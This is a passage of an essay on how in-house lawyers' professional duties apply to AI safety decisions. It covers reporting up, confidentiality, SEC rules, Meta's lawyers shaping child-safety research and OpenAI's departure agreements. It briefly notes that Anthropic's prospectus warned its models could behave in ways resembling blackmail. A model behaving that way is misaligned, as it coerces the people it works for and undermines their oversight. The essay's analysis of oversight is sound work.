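The duty arises only if the lawyer knows that somebody in the company is doing something wrong, intends to, or refuses to do something the law requires. Suspicion is not enough, although a lawyer can't ignore the obvious. This test is hard to meet for a lawyer who relies on other people's summaries of technical work. A lawyer who reads only that a model "passed with mitigations" won't know if the evaluators tested an older version. An executive can therefore keep the duty from arising by telling the lawyer less. California relaxes the test a little. A lawyer there must know what the executive is doing, but the duty arises even if the lawyer only reasonably should know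 that the conduct is unlawful and likely to injure the company.

The conduct must also relate to the lawyer's work for the company. A general counsel's work covers almost everything, but an employment lawyer who overhears in the canteen that somebody skipped a safety test has a much weaker connection to the matter.

Next, the conduct must violate either a legal obligation to the company or a law for which the company could be held responsible. An officer who lies to the directors about test results probably breaches a duty to the company. An illegal release is the second kind of violation. A reckless plan, or a model that frightens its testers, does not meet either condition.

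Finally, the violation must be likely to cause substantial injury to the organisation. Injury to the public counts only if it also harms the company, through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. If a model made an epidemic slightly more likely, in a way that nobody could trace to its developer, it might injure many people without injuring the company. Rule 1.13 would then give the company's lawyers no duty to raise concerns about the danger.

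If all the conditions hold, the lawyer must refer the matter upwards, as far as the highest authority if necessary. The lawyer need not do this if it would not serve the company, for instance because the executive had misunderstood the law and has now accepted the advice. According to the D.C. Bar, the highest authority is ordinarily the board of directors, but the law may place it elsewhere, such as with the independent directors. At Anthropic it is presumably the board, since the Trust appoints directors but does not run the company. The highest authority is harder to identify at OpenAI, because its Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over safety decisions but belongs to the nonprofit, while much of the lawyers' work is for the commercial company.

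Lawyers may also take a matter to the board when they have no duty to, if they reasonably believe that it is important enough and that doing so is in the company's interest. This covers a release that is lawful but dangerous. However, a general counsel who has no duty to report can't tell the chief executive, "I have no choice," and must openly choose to go over his head.

If the board will not act, Rule 1.13 allows the lawyer to disclose confidential information outside the company, which is called reporting out, under stricter conditions. The conduct must clearly violate the law, the lawyer must reasonably believe that it is reasonably certain to cause the company substantial injury, and the lawyer may reveal only what is necessary to prevent that injury. This permission does not cover information from an assignment to investigate or defend against an alleged violation. If a developer asked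 a lawyer to investigate whether an incident like the Hugging Face break-in was unlawful, the lawyer could not use this permission to disclose what they learned, even though they might know more about the incident than anyone else.

### Refusing to help, warning outsiders and resigning

Model Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to help a client with conduct that the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, though the lawyer may still explain the legal consequences of a plan. For example, a lawyer can tell executives the penalty for falsifying a safety report but cannot help them write the false report. The rule restricts only the lawyer's own work. A lawyer's refusal can delay a release if the company needs a legal document to launch, but it has little effect if engineers can launch without one.

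Confidentiality is the main obstacle to warning the public. Model Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers to reveal information about their work for a client. The most relevant of its several exceptions lets a lawyer disclose what is necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", even if nobody is breaking the law. In the official comment's example, a client has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply, and the lawyer may warn the authorities if people who drink the water face a present and substantial risk of serious disease.

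The exception fits near-certain harm better than the unlikely but catastrophic harm an AI model might cause. If a safety team estimates a 2% chance that someone will use a new model to kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is 200 deaths, but no particular death is reasonably certain, so the lawyer would probably have to keep quiet. The same lawyer could speak about a contaminated well that was almost certain to kill one person. A lawyer might argue that a 2% chance of mass murder is already a "present and substantial threat", the phrase used in the comment, but would risk their career by relying on that argument.

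The duty of confidentiality is strict because executives who expected their lawyer to disclose every alarming estimate would stop sharing estimates, and the lawyer then could not advise on them. The California rules justify confidentiality partly with the claim that "almost all clients follow the advice given", for which they cite only lawyers' experience. The claim may be true of ordinary clients, but it gives little reassurance about the rare client who ignores the advice with catastrophic results.

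Under Model Rule 1.16, a lawyer must withdraw if continuing would mean breaking the law or the professional rules, and may withdraw if the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant. A lawyer in private practice who withdraws loses one client, but an in-house lawyer has only one client and usually has to resign. The duty of confidentiality continues afterwards, so outsiders learn that the lawyer has left but not why. If the lawyer resigned or lost the job over a matter that required reporting up, the lawyer must make sure the board knows about the departure.

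The ABA strengthened Rule 1.16 in 2023. The amended rule requires lawyers to inquire into the facts throughout their work for a client, and to withdraw if the client persists in using their services for crime or fraud. The D.C. Bar Rules of Professional Conduct Review Committee's *Final Report for Public Comment* (2026) lists six states that have made similar changes, and California is not among them. The committee thinks lawyers already had these duties. The ABA was worried about money laundering, so the warning signs it suggests concern matters such as who owns the client and where the money comes from, which have little to do with unsafe models. But the duty to inquire is general, so it still makes it harder for a lawyer to justify not asking for a model's test results.

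Junior lawyers get less help from the rules. Model Rule 5.2 holds them responsible for plain wrongdoing even when they act on orders. But a junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty does not break the rules. Many questions about AI releases are arguable because the laws are new and the evidence is technical. A general counsel's reasonable but mistaken reading can therefore settle the matter for the whole legal department.

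### California lets lawyers say less

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are based in Silicon Valley. In-house lawyers who work there must follow California's professional conduct rules, which restrict disclosure more than the ABA's Model Rules do.

California requires lawyers to report up but forbids them to reveal confidential information while doing so. If the board insists on breaking the law, the lawyer must keep acting in the company's lawful interest, and may, or in some cases must, resign. California, like the District of Columbia, does not adopt the ABA's permission to report out for the company's protection.

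The state's only comparable exception to confidentiality is for a criminal act that the lawyer reasonably believes is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Before disclosing anything, the lawyer must try to talk the client out of the act, if that is reasonable, and must tell the client that disclosure is possible. The lawyer may then reveal only what is necessary to prevent the crime. The lawyer will nearly always have to seek to withdraw as well, so using the exception usually means giving up the job.

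The exception also covers crimes by people other than the client, so a developer's lawyer could probably warn the police if a user were planning a murder with a model's help. It fits an accident or an autonomous agent much less well. A model is not a person and cannot commit a crime under present law, so if a safety team feared that the model itself would do something lethal, the lawyer would have to identify a human crime behind it. The ABA's exception depends on the harm and does not require a crime.

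California's Rule 1.2.1 bars lawyers from helping a client violate any law, including one that carries only a civil fine, while the ABA's rule covers only crimes and fraud. A developer could break a civil AI safety statute without committing either, and only California's rule would then bar its lawyers from helping. California lawyers therefore have more grounds for refusing to help with a bad release than lawyers under the ABA's rules, though they have fewer grounds for telling anyone about it.

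### Federal duties at listed companies

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 307 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to set minimum standards for lawyers who practise before it on behalf of companies with public investors. The SEC set these standards in Part 205 of its regulations, published in *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003).

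Part 205 applies to lawyers who deal with the SEC for a company, or who advise on securities law about documents that they know the company will file. It also applies to their supervisors, including the general counsel. It covers a lawyer who advises on how a prospectus should describe the dangers of AI models, but not one who only negotiates leases for data centres. The ABA complained that the original proposal would cover lawyers with little connection to the filings. Fifty academics replied that a narrow rule would encourage companies to keep their lawyers' signatures off documents.

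The duty to report applies when there is "evidence of a material violation". Such violations include serious breaches of securities law or of fiduciary duty and any "similar" violation of federal or state law. The lawyer need not know that a violation has happened, but there must be credible evidence from which it would be unreasonable for a competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. The law professors Cramton and Cohen call this double negative "troublesome". Under this standard, a lawyer has no duty to report evidence if competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about it.

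The lawyer then proceeds as follows:

1. The lawyer reports the evidence to the chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive.
2. The chief legal officer investigates. If there is a violation, this officer must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond properly. If there is none, the officer explains why to the lawyer.
3. If no appropriate response comes within a reasonable time, the lawyer reports to the board's audit committee, to another committee of directors who are not employees, or to the full board. A lawyer who reasonably thinks the executives would do nothing can start here.
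4. A lawyer who is still dissatisfied explains why to the executives and directors concerned.

A junior lawyer can meet the duty by reporting to a supervisor, but may take the matter further if the supervisor does not comply. A company can also set up a special committee of directors to receive these reports, and that committee can notify the SEC.

This is a better escalation route than safety researchers have, because it specifies who receives the report and lets a lawyer go around an executive who is part of the problem. But a response can count as appropriate if the company, with the directors' consent, has a lawyer review the evidence and that lawyer advises that the company has a "colorable" (at least arguable) defence. This is a large gap, because arguable defences are not hard to find when a law is new.

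In November 2002 the SEC proposed going further, with a rule it called "noisy withdrawal". An outside lawyer who got no proper response to serious wrongdoing would in some cases have had to stop representing the company and tell the SEC. An employed lawyer could have stayed but would have had to disown any tainted filing. Many lawyers objected that this would damage clients' trust and exceeded the SEC's powers. The SEC then suggested that the company should report its lawyer's withdrawal instead, but it adopted neither version. Lawyers are allowed but not required to disclose confidential information to the SEC to prevent a violation that would seriously harm the finances of the company or its investors.

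California lawyers who use this permission take some risk. The SEC maintains that its rule overrides conflicting state rules and protects lawyers who comply in good faith, but several bar associations and law firms questioned whether Congress had given the SEC the power to override state ethics rules.

Anthropic's lawyers came under Part 205 before its shares started trading. The rule covers any company that has filed a registration statement, the document required for a public share sale, even if the statement has not yet taken effect. Anthropic filed its statement publicly on 26 October 2026, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026), and its shares began trading on 19 November, as Stokel-Walker reports. It had submitted a confidential draft by 1 June, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026), but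 the SEC does not generally treat such drafts as filed, so October is the safer starting date.

Google and Meta have been public companies for years, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, listed in June. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO that month, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* (2026), but Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026. OpenAI's lawyers are probably still not covered by Part 205.

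A listing also turns some statements about safety into statements to investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models could behave in ways resembling blackmail and that their abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. If executives knew such a passage was materially false, the lawyers who advised on it would have to report up. But the company could correct the passage and still release the model. Because Part 205 protects investors from not being told about a danger, it does nothing for people exposed to a danger the company has disclosed.

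### One release in three versions

Suppose a publicly traded AI developer in California has a policy of having outside biologists test each new model for ten days before launch. The head of product wants to end testing of an upcoming model after three days, and a lawyer on the product team finds out.

In one version, the ten-day test is in the company's published safety framework, and a law such as California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. The lawyer knows the facts, the launch is part of her work, and the company would be breaking the law. The condition in doubt is whether this would substantially injure the company. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is small next to the $16.3 billion that Anthropic, for example, took in during the first half of 2026. She would therefore have to point to likely lawsuits, lost customers or damage to the share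 price. If she reasonably should see that these are serious, she must report up. She also can't write a launch document that helps the company break the law.

If the board goes ahead, a determined lawyer still has considerable options, though nearly all of them are inside the company. In California she can resign, but she can tell outsiders only if she can show that a lethal crime is likely. If the company has told investors that it follows its framework, and she advised on that filing, Part 205 gives her a second route to the directors and perhaps permission to inform the SEC. Under the ABA's rules, she could also report outside the company if the breach were clear and serious injury to the company were reasonably certain.

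In a second version, the ten-day test appears only in an internal policy that no law makes binding. If the head of product has authority to waive the policy, shortening the test breaks no rule. The lawyer can advise against it and may choose to tell the board. She would have a duty to report if he hid the change from directors who had ordered the test, because he would then probably be breaching his duty to the company. A policy that the board adopted and only the board can waive therefore gives the lawyer much more to enforce than one that a manager wrote and can rewrite.

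A published company policy that no safety statute enforces falls somewhere between these two versions. Breaking it might mislead customers or investors, which could itself be unlawful. OpenAI's promise to consult its Safety Advisory Group may be such a policy.

In the third version, the company runs the full ten days. The biologists report that the model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, but the result is just below the framework's threshold, and the executives release the model. The company has broken no law, policy or promise, and the lawyer's only duty is to give honest advice. She may still take her worry to the board, which can lawfully ignore it. The ABA's confidentiality exception for reasonably certain death probably does not apply, and California's is even less likely to.

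The third release could easily be the most dangerous, because a three-day test of a harmless model endangers nobody. The lawyer's duties weaken across the three versions because the legal violation gets smaller, regardless of the danger. Stronger professional rules for lawyers would not change this much, but a legislature could change it by making it unlawful to release a model that its developer has good reason to think is dangerous.

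### Whether employed lawyers are independent enough

The preamble to the Model Rules refers to a lawyer's interest in "remaining an ethical person while earning a satisfactory living". In *Akzo Nobel*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that employment makes this harder. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar, and his employer had signed an agreement to respect his professional independence. The court ruled that no such agreement could give an employee the independence of an outside lawyer. It also noted that an employer can give its lawyer other tasks, such as coordinating policy, which tie the lawyer more closely to the business.

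The court's argument about money applies especially strongly to AI developers, because they often pay staff partly in shares. A lawyer whose savings consist of stock in a newly listed company has a personal reason to want the next launch to succeed. An outside lawyer with thirty clients depends less on any one of them for income.

The argument for in-house lawyers is that they know more and hear about problems sooner. Akzo Nobel argued that companies increasingly had to judge for themselves whether they were complying with competition law, and so needed advice from lawyers who worked inside them. AI developers are in a similar position. An outside firm may learn of a release only when someone sends it a memo to approve, while an in-house lawyer can be in the meeting where an engineer first suggests shortening a test. The in-house lawyer also has a better idea of whom to ask when an answer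 seems doubtful.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different parts of independence. Outside lawyers usually have more security, while in-house lawyers have more access. The court was deciding a case about privilege, so it didn't need to consider who was more likely to prevent a violation. An in-house lawyer may well be better at that, as long as somebody protects their job. An outside firm that earns a fifth of its fees from a single developer also has a lot to lose. For a serious dispute, the directors could hire their own outside lawyer and let the in-house lawyer explain where to look.

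### Could safety researchers have a profession?

Licensed professional engineers in the United States have a duty that would suit safety staff better than the lawyers' rules. Their national society's code puts public safety first. When overruling an engineer's judgement endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The duty depends on the danger, so it would cover the lawful release in the third version.

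However, most states don't require engineers who work for manufacturers to hold a licence. The code therefore binds people who design public bridges more firmly than people who design cars or rockets. A safety profession with the same exemption would leave out nearly everyone at an AI developer.

A licence also gives its holder little power unless the law reserves some task for licence holders. On the night before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. A vice-president in Utah signed it instead. If AI law required a licensed evaluator's signature on a model's safety report, a company could not get around a refusal by having an unlicensed executive sign. It could still look for a more compliant evaluator, so the profession would need to discipline members who signed reports they should not have.

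Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, made a similar proposal in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024). She would require the engineers who build commercial AI systems to hold licences and follow professional standards, and would make them liable for malpractice. Giving the builders duties of their own would help with a weakness of separate safety staff. But it would also mean licensing a very large number of people, many of whom do no dangerous work. Licensing only those who certify the most capable models would be easier and would cover most of the decisions discussed here.

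The main objection to licensing AI safety staff is that the field may be too young. Bar examiners can test whether a candidate knows the rules of evidence, but safety researchers still disagree about what a good evaluation is, and a standard written one year may be obsolete the next. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, partly because it thought licensing was premature. American licensing boards later offered a software engineering exam but dropped it after only 81 people took it in six years. Few employers required the licence, so there was little reason to get one.

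Developers could also capture a licensing board. The largest ones employ many of the leading experts, who might write standards that suit their employers or keep out smaller competitors. Qualified evaluators are also so scarce that a slow examination system could reduce the amount of checking done.

Insurance offers a more limited model. American property insurers must appoint a qualified actuary to give an opinion on whether they have set aside enough money for claims. If the board replaces the actuary, the insurer must tell the state regulator within days, and then report any disagreements it had with the actuary about the opinion in the previous two years. This resembles the noisy withdrawal rule that the SEC did not adopt, but the company makes the report, so the actuary does not have to break a confidence. A law could impose the same duty on AI developers before anyone agrees on a syllabus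 for safety researchers. It need only require each developer to name the person who signs its safety reports, and to tell a regulator when it replaces that person and what they had disagreed about.

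## When the legal department restrains safety staff

An in-house lawyer's job is to protect the company, and a company is sometimes safer in court when its safety staff have written less. Lawyers and safety staff usually agree when a dangerous release is also unlawful, but they can disagree about whether employees should study a danger, write it down, or talk about it after leaving the company.

### Why a written warning worries a lawyer

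In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents to the other, a process called discovery. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to starve herself, and her parents sue the developer. If a researcher had emailed a manager six months earlier that the model gave dangerous dieting advice in 12 of 50 tests, the parents' lawyer could use that email to prove that the company knew of the danger. In California, a company whose managers knew of a danger and consciously disregarded it may also have to pay punitive damages, which can far exceed the compensation for the injury.

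A good lawyer who saw the email would tell the company to fix the model, but a worse one might tell the researcher to stop sending such emails, which is cheaper in the short run. A court can hold a company liable for a danger it should have known about, so ignorance is not a complete defence. A record that the company found and repaired a fault can also help it in court. The most damaging document for a company is a clear warning that its executives ignored, and a lawyer often has more influence over what staff write than over what executives do.

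Much legal advice about documents is harmless. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta in a privilege dispute, cites a guide for in-house lawyers on avoiding the "Internal Document from Hell". The guide recommends that employees label their opinions as opinions and avoid legal conclusions such as "this is negligence". A safety report can omit that phrase without losing information, but if a lawyer changes a count such as "12 of 50" to "some concerning outputs", the report becomes much less informative, including for the executives who read it.

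In a case about competition, not safety, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. He wrote that he was taken aback by the lengths to which Google went to avoid a paper trail. The government had also complained that employees copied lawyers into ordinary business emails to make the emails look privileged, but Mehta did not punish Google for either practice.

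### The research on children at Meta

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Cayce Savage and Jason Sattizahn, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children who used its virtual reality headsets. They were among six current and former employees who alleged that Meta used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive research, according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). The six said this began after Congress scrutinised the company in 2021, the year another employee, Frances Haugen, leaked its research on teenagers.

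Cayce Savage says that in 2022 she became the first researcher at Meta to work only on whether its virtual reality software was safe for children. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025), she testified that the company gave her a "legal counterpart" who told her what she could research and checked that her reports would not create "risk" if they became public. She wanted to find out what percentage of children in virtual reality experienced harms such as bullying and sexual solicitation, but she said Meta did not allow it, and she felt she would risk her job if she insisted.

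*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) accuses Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers. Sattizahn recalled an order to erase evidence that people had solicited children in Germany, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. A letter from senators to Zuckerberg, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn, cites the whistleblowers' documents as evidence that Meta required data to be destroyed. It also describes guidance not to ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image.

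Meta denied the allegations. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, called the examples cherry-picked, according to techyes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. The company also said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in the division that makes the headsets. That many studies would make a general ban on such research unlikely, but the figure does not address Savage's narrower complaint that she could not measure how often children came to harm.

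Meta's lawyers may have had a lawful reason for caution. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts the collection of data about children under 13 without a parent's consent, so a lawyer ought to review a study of young children. But the law also gives companies that run general-audience services a reason to avoid learning users' ages, because most of their duties towards a young child begin when they actually know the child's age. Savage testified that Meta would have had to remove underage users if it had acknowledged them, which would have reduced the user numbers it reported to shareholders. This gives Meta a plausible motive for avoiding that knowledge, but it doesn't prove that any particular lawyer acted on it.

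### Privilege and the crime-fraud exception

Legal privilege keeps confidential communications between a lawyer and a client out of court if they were made to get or give legal advice. In 1981 the US Supreme Court confirmed that privilege can cover messages between a company's lawyers and its ordinary employees. Privilege protects the messages but not the facts in them, so emailing a lawyer about a model's failures does not make the failures themselves secret.

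Attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, so management can waive it but the researcher cannot. A researcher who sends a warning only to the legal department may therefore create a record that only management can release.

Privilege does not protect a client who uses a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud. Under the District of Columbia's crime-fraud exception, the party seeking the documents must show probable cause that the client consulted the lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and misused the advice. The exception also covers some other misconduct that undermines the legal process. In a case about Meta's use of authors' books to train AI, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California declined to apply the exception in its *Discovery Order* because the disputed document was written after the alleged crime.

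The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over the effects of Instagram and Facebook on teenagers. In discovery, Meta handed over four documents and then claimed privilege and took them back. They contained messages from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta's researchers recounted lawyers' advice. Judge Yvonne Williams described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* of October 2025:

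- In two documents, researchers relayed advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them.
- Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits.
- The last recounted legal advice on a presentation about harmful content that researchers planned to give to Meta's executives.

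The last document matters most for the independence of safety staff, because executives cannot act on a warning that lawyers have weakened before the executives see it.

Williams ruled that the exception applied. Meta was already a defendant in related lawsuits when its lawyers gave the advice, and she found probable cause that the company had sought and followed it to obscure its possible liability. She did not decide whether Meta had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

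In January 2026, Williams refused to reconsider. Within days, two California courts reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a federal judge had the employees' sworn statements and found that versions of the research from before and after the legal advice still existed. A state judge in Los Angeles held that legal advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it is privileged, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

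The California judges have the better argument about edited reports, since a company that keeps the original and hands it over has hidden little from a court. Their reasoning is weaker for a study that lawyers blocked before it began, because there is no original to hand over. Under the Los Angeles ruling, a company's opponents can point out that the research is missing, but they can't read the lawyers' advice that may explain why.

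Meta asked the District's Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's ruling, and the court refused in July 2026. It would have intervened only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), so it did not fully endorse her reasoning. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that in August, Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion to settle with a large group of states, while still denying their allegations. The settlement also resolves the District's lawsuit, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026). No court is known to have reversed Williams's ruling, but a full appeal now looks unlikely, and the ruling does not bind California courts, where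 most large AI developers are based.

All of these courts were deciding who could read the lawyers' advice, not whether the lawyers should have given it.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also presided over the Musk trial, took a different approach in the states' case against Meta that may be more useful to safety staff. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her view that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which privilege does not protect. She added that even if a lawyer's instruction to change a report were privileged, a researcher could generally still testify about what the original contained. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that in May a magistrate judge in the same litigation had ruled that lawyers' advice on altering a slide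 deck was privileged but ordered Meta to produce the original deck.

If other courts follow this approach, an AI developer could not hide an evaluation result by having a lawyer soften it. But Gonzalez Rogers intended to decide message by message, and she protected one document that was entirely a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media.

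Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that cigarette makers had defrauded the public about smoking, and that their lawyers had unlawfully controlled safety research by telling scientists what to study and vetting the results. No court has found after a trial that lawyers at Meta or an AI developer did the same.

### The chatbot rules that lawyers approved

At Meta, lawyers also approved a chatbot policy that child safety staff had strong reason to oppose. An internal rulebook that Reuters disclosed in August 2025 allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

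Meta called the passages erroneous. A simple slip seems unlikely, because the separate limit for children under 13 suggests that somebody had thought about where to draw the line. Still, the lawyers who approved the rulebook may not have read every example, or may have checked only whether the rules were lawful. A lawyer asked only about lawfulness could have answered honestly and still approved a rule that was plainly bad for children. Colleagues might have taken the legal department's approval as a judgement that the rules were safe, and an objector would have had to argue against the lawyers as well as the product managers.

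Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and admitted that it had enforced its rules inconsistently. It did not give Reuters the revised rulebook. About two weeks later, it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and limiting which AI characters teenagers could use. The changes were sensible, but they came from a journalist's questions rather than the internal review, which had approved the rules.

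### OpenAI's departure agreements

Lawyers can also restrain safety staff after they leave. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

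When Jacob Hilton, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2023, he signed an agreement not to criticise the company. He later wrote that he signed only to keep his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed that this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. The number of former employees who signed is unknown, partly because the agreement was secret. Outsiders who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI had no way of knowing that some had promised not to.

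Sam Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. OpenAI may well never have carried out the threat, but the threat was enough to make Hilton sign.

Piper then published documents that made the executives' ignorance harder to believe. Altman had signed company papers in April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' equity. Chief executives sign many long documents without studying them, so his signature shows only that he could have known about these powers. Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer and previously general counsel, had a weaker excuse because he had signed a termination letter that plainly gave an employee 60 days to sign a release or lose the equity. Kwon said his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and that it was his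 fault nobody had caught it sooner.

In Mira Murati's account of the supposed legal exemption, Kwon was the lawyer whose answer helped send a model to safety review. He also signed a letter that pressured departing staff to give up the right to criticise OpenAI. The same legal department can evidently do both, so safety staff cannot assume that a strong general counsel will take their side.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual, and said it was removing the clause from its standard papers. They still had to protect confidential information.

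Other developers besides OpenAI have used such clauses. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that his company had routinely put them in severance agreements, although it had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing them because they conflicted with its mission. Meta went further and enforced one in 2025, when it obtained an arbitrator's order barring a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company, according to Tech Policy Press' *Former Exec Sarah Wynn-Williams Testifies on Facebook's Courtship of China*. Despite the order, she testified to a Senate subcommittee.

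### What secrecy protects

Confidentiality is much easier to justify than a ban on criticism. A former safety researcher may know how to steal a model's weights, or which prompts get past its safeguards against biological weapons. Publishing either could endanger people, and publishing the training methods would help competitors. But a researcher can say that a company is careless without revealing any of this. OpenAI kept confidentiality when it dropped the ban on criticism, which seems right.

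Privilege also has a good defence. Suppose an engineer suspects that a new training set contains medical records the company has no right to use. Privilege lets her write to a lawyer at once, without worrying that a clumsy sentence will appear in a lawsuit, and the lawyer can get the records removed before training begins. If she thought a court would read her email, she might not ask anyone. Williams, who ruled against Meta, herself quoted a remark attributed to the lawyer and statesman Elihu Root, that half of a decent lawyer's work is telling clients "that they are damned fools and should stop."

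Counsel may also be the only person who can stop an unlawful act. An executive can dismiss a researcher's warning about a release as too cautious, but has more trouble dismissing a lawyer who says the release would be a crime and refuses to work on it. A safety team that kept lawyers out of its discussions would lose that support.

These are good reasons to protect a question to a lawyer and the lawyer's answer, but weaker reasons to protect a test result, which the researcher produced to learn about the model rather than to get legal advice. The Chamber fears that uncertain privilege will discourage companies from consulting lawyers at all. It may discourage some consultations, but a large AI developer faces so many lawsuits that it can hardly do without lawyers.

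### Possible remedies

A developer could stop routing safety findings through lawyers. Researchers would file each report in a system that keeps the first version, and send it directly to the executives and the safety committee. A lawyer could add advice in a separate, privileged note but could not edit the report. Lawyers would still need to review studies that collect personal data. To keep them from blocking a study because its result might be embarrassing, the company could require them to name, in writing, the law that any blocked study would break.

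Such a rule would give the company's opponents more documents, some of them badly worded, and probably make some lawsuits more expensive to settle. More seriously, researchers might censor themselves once they knew no lawyer would check their wording. Training them to write carefully would help, but it could also teach them to leave out the numbers.

A board or safety committee could also have its own lawyer. The general counsel represents the company but usually takes instructions from the chief executive, which is awkward when the committee doubts what the chief executive has told it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the audit committees of listed companies hire their own lawyers at the company's expense. It does not give safety committees the same right, but a developer could grant it in the committee's charter. The committee should choose the lawyer itself, because a firm that hopes for more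 work from the general counsel has a reason to give advice the general counsel will like.

The fees would be trivial for a large developer. The larger drawbacks are delay and the outside lawyer's lack of inside knowledge, since the lawyer may not know which evaluation to ask about. Executives might also share less with a committee that brings its own lawyer to every meeting. The lawyer could not help with a finding that never reached the committee, so this remedy works best with direct reporting.

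The Meta settlement instead requires an independent auditor who has broad access to company information and can communicate directly with the state attorneys general, according to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026), although a judge still had to approve the agreement. An auditor can ask why nobody measured a particular harm, which a court reviewing existing documents cannot easily do. But employees may write less if they expect the auditor to share what they write with law enforcement, and Meta could still claim privilege over some of what the auditor wants to see.

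Legislators could make ignorance less useful to developers by requiring them to test for specified dangers and keep the results. They could also protect some safety records from use in lawsuits, as Congress did for hospitals in 2005. A hospital's analyses of medical errors are privileged if it prepares them for an approved safety organisation, but the patient's own records are not. A similar law for AI might protect a researcher's frank analysis but let courts see the test logs. Researchers would have less reason to hold back, but people injured by a model could lose their best evidence that the company knew of the danger. Executives would also have one less reason to act on a warning, so a legislature should offer this protection only if the analysis goes to a regulator who can act on it.

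## Government lawyers who resisted official policy

Outsiders rarely learn how a company lawyer's dispute with an executive ended, because legal privilege covers most of the evidence. Governments keep their lawyers' advice secret too, but trials, inquiries and leaks have exposed several disputes in detail. In most of these, a lawyer told the government that something it was doing or planning was unlawful. Two of the disputes quickly led to partial changes in policy.

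### Moltke and the Soviet prisoners

During the Second World War, Helmuth James von Moltke worked on international law for the Abwehr, German military intelligence. His section advised on whether the high command's orders complied with the Geneva and Hague Conventions. He could not stop an order, but his opinions went to the head of the Abwehr, Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, who could take them to Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the chief of the high command.

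On 8 September 1941, less than three months after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the high command issued rules for Soviet prisoners of war. Guards were to fire on escaping prisoners immediately and without warning, according to Stiftung Sächsische Gedenkstätten's *Wehrmacht and prisoners of war*. The rules also equipped the camp police with clubs and whips.

A week later Canaris sent Keitel a protest that historians generally credit Moltke with drafting. Canaris conceded the best argument for the rules, that the Soviet Union had not joined the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, but argued that the general law of war still applied. Since the 18th century, armies had come to treat captivity as "neither revenge nor punishment, but solely protective custody", meant only to keep prisoners from fighting again. He added that the rules would strengthen Soviet resistance and leave Germany unable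 to complain if the Soviets mistreated German prisoners.

Keitel wrote on the memorandum that the objections came from "the military concept of chivalrous warfare". He added that this war was the destruction of an ideology and that he therefore approved and backed the measures. He did not dispute the legal reasoning, so a better legal argument would not have helped.

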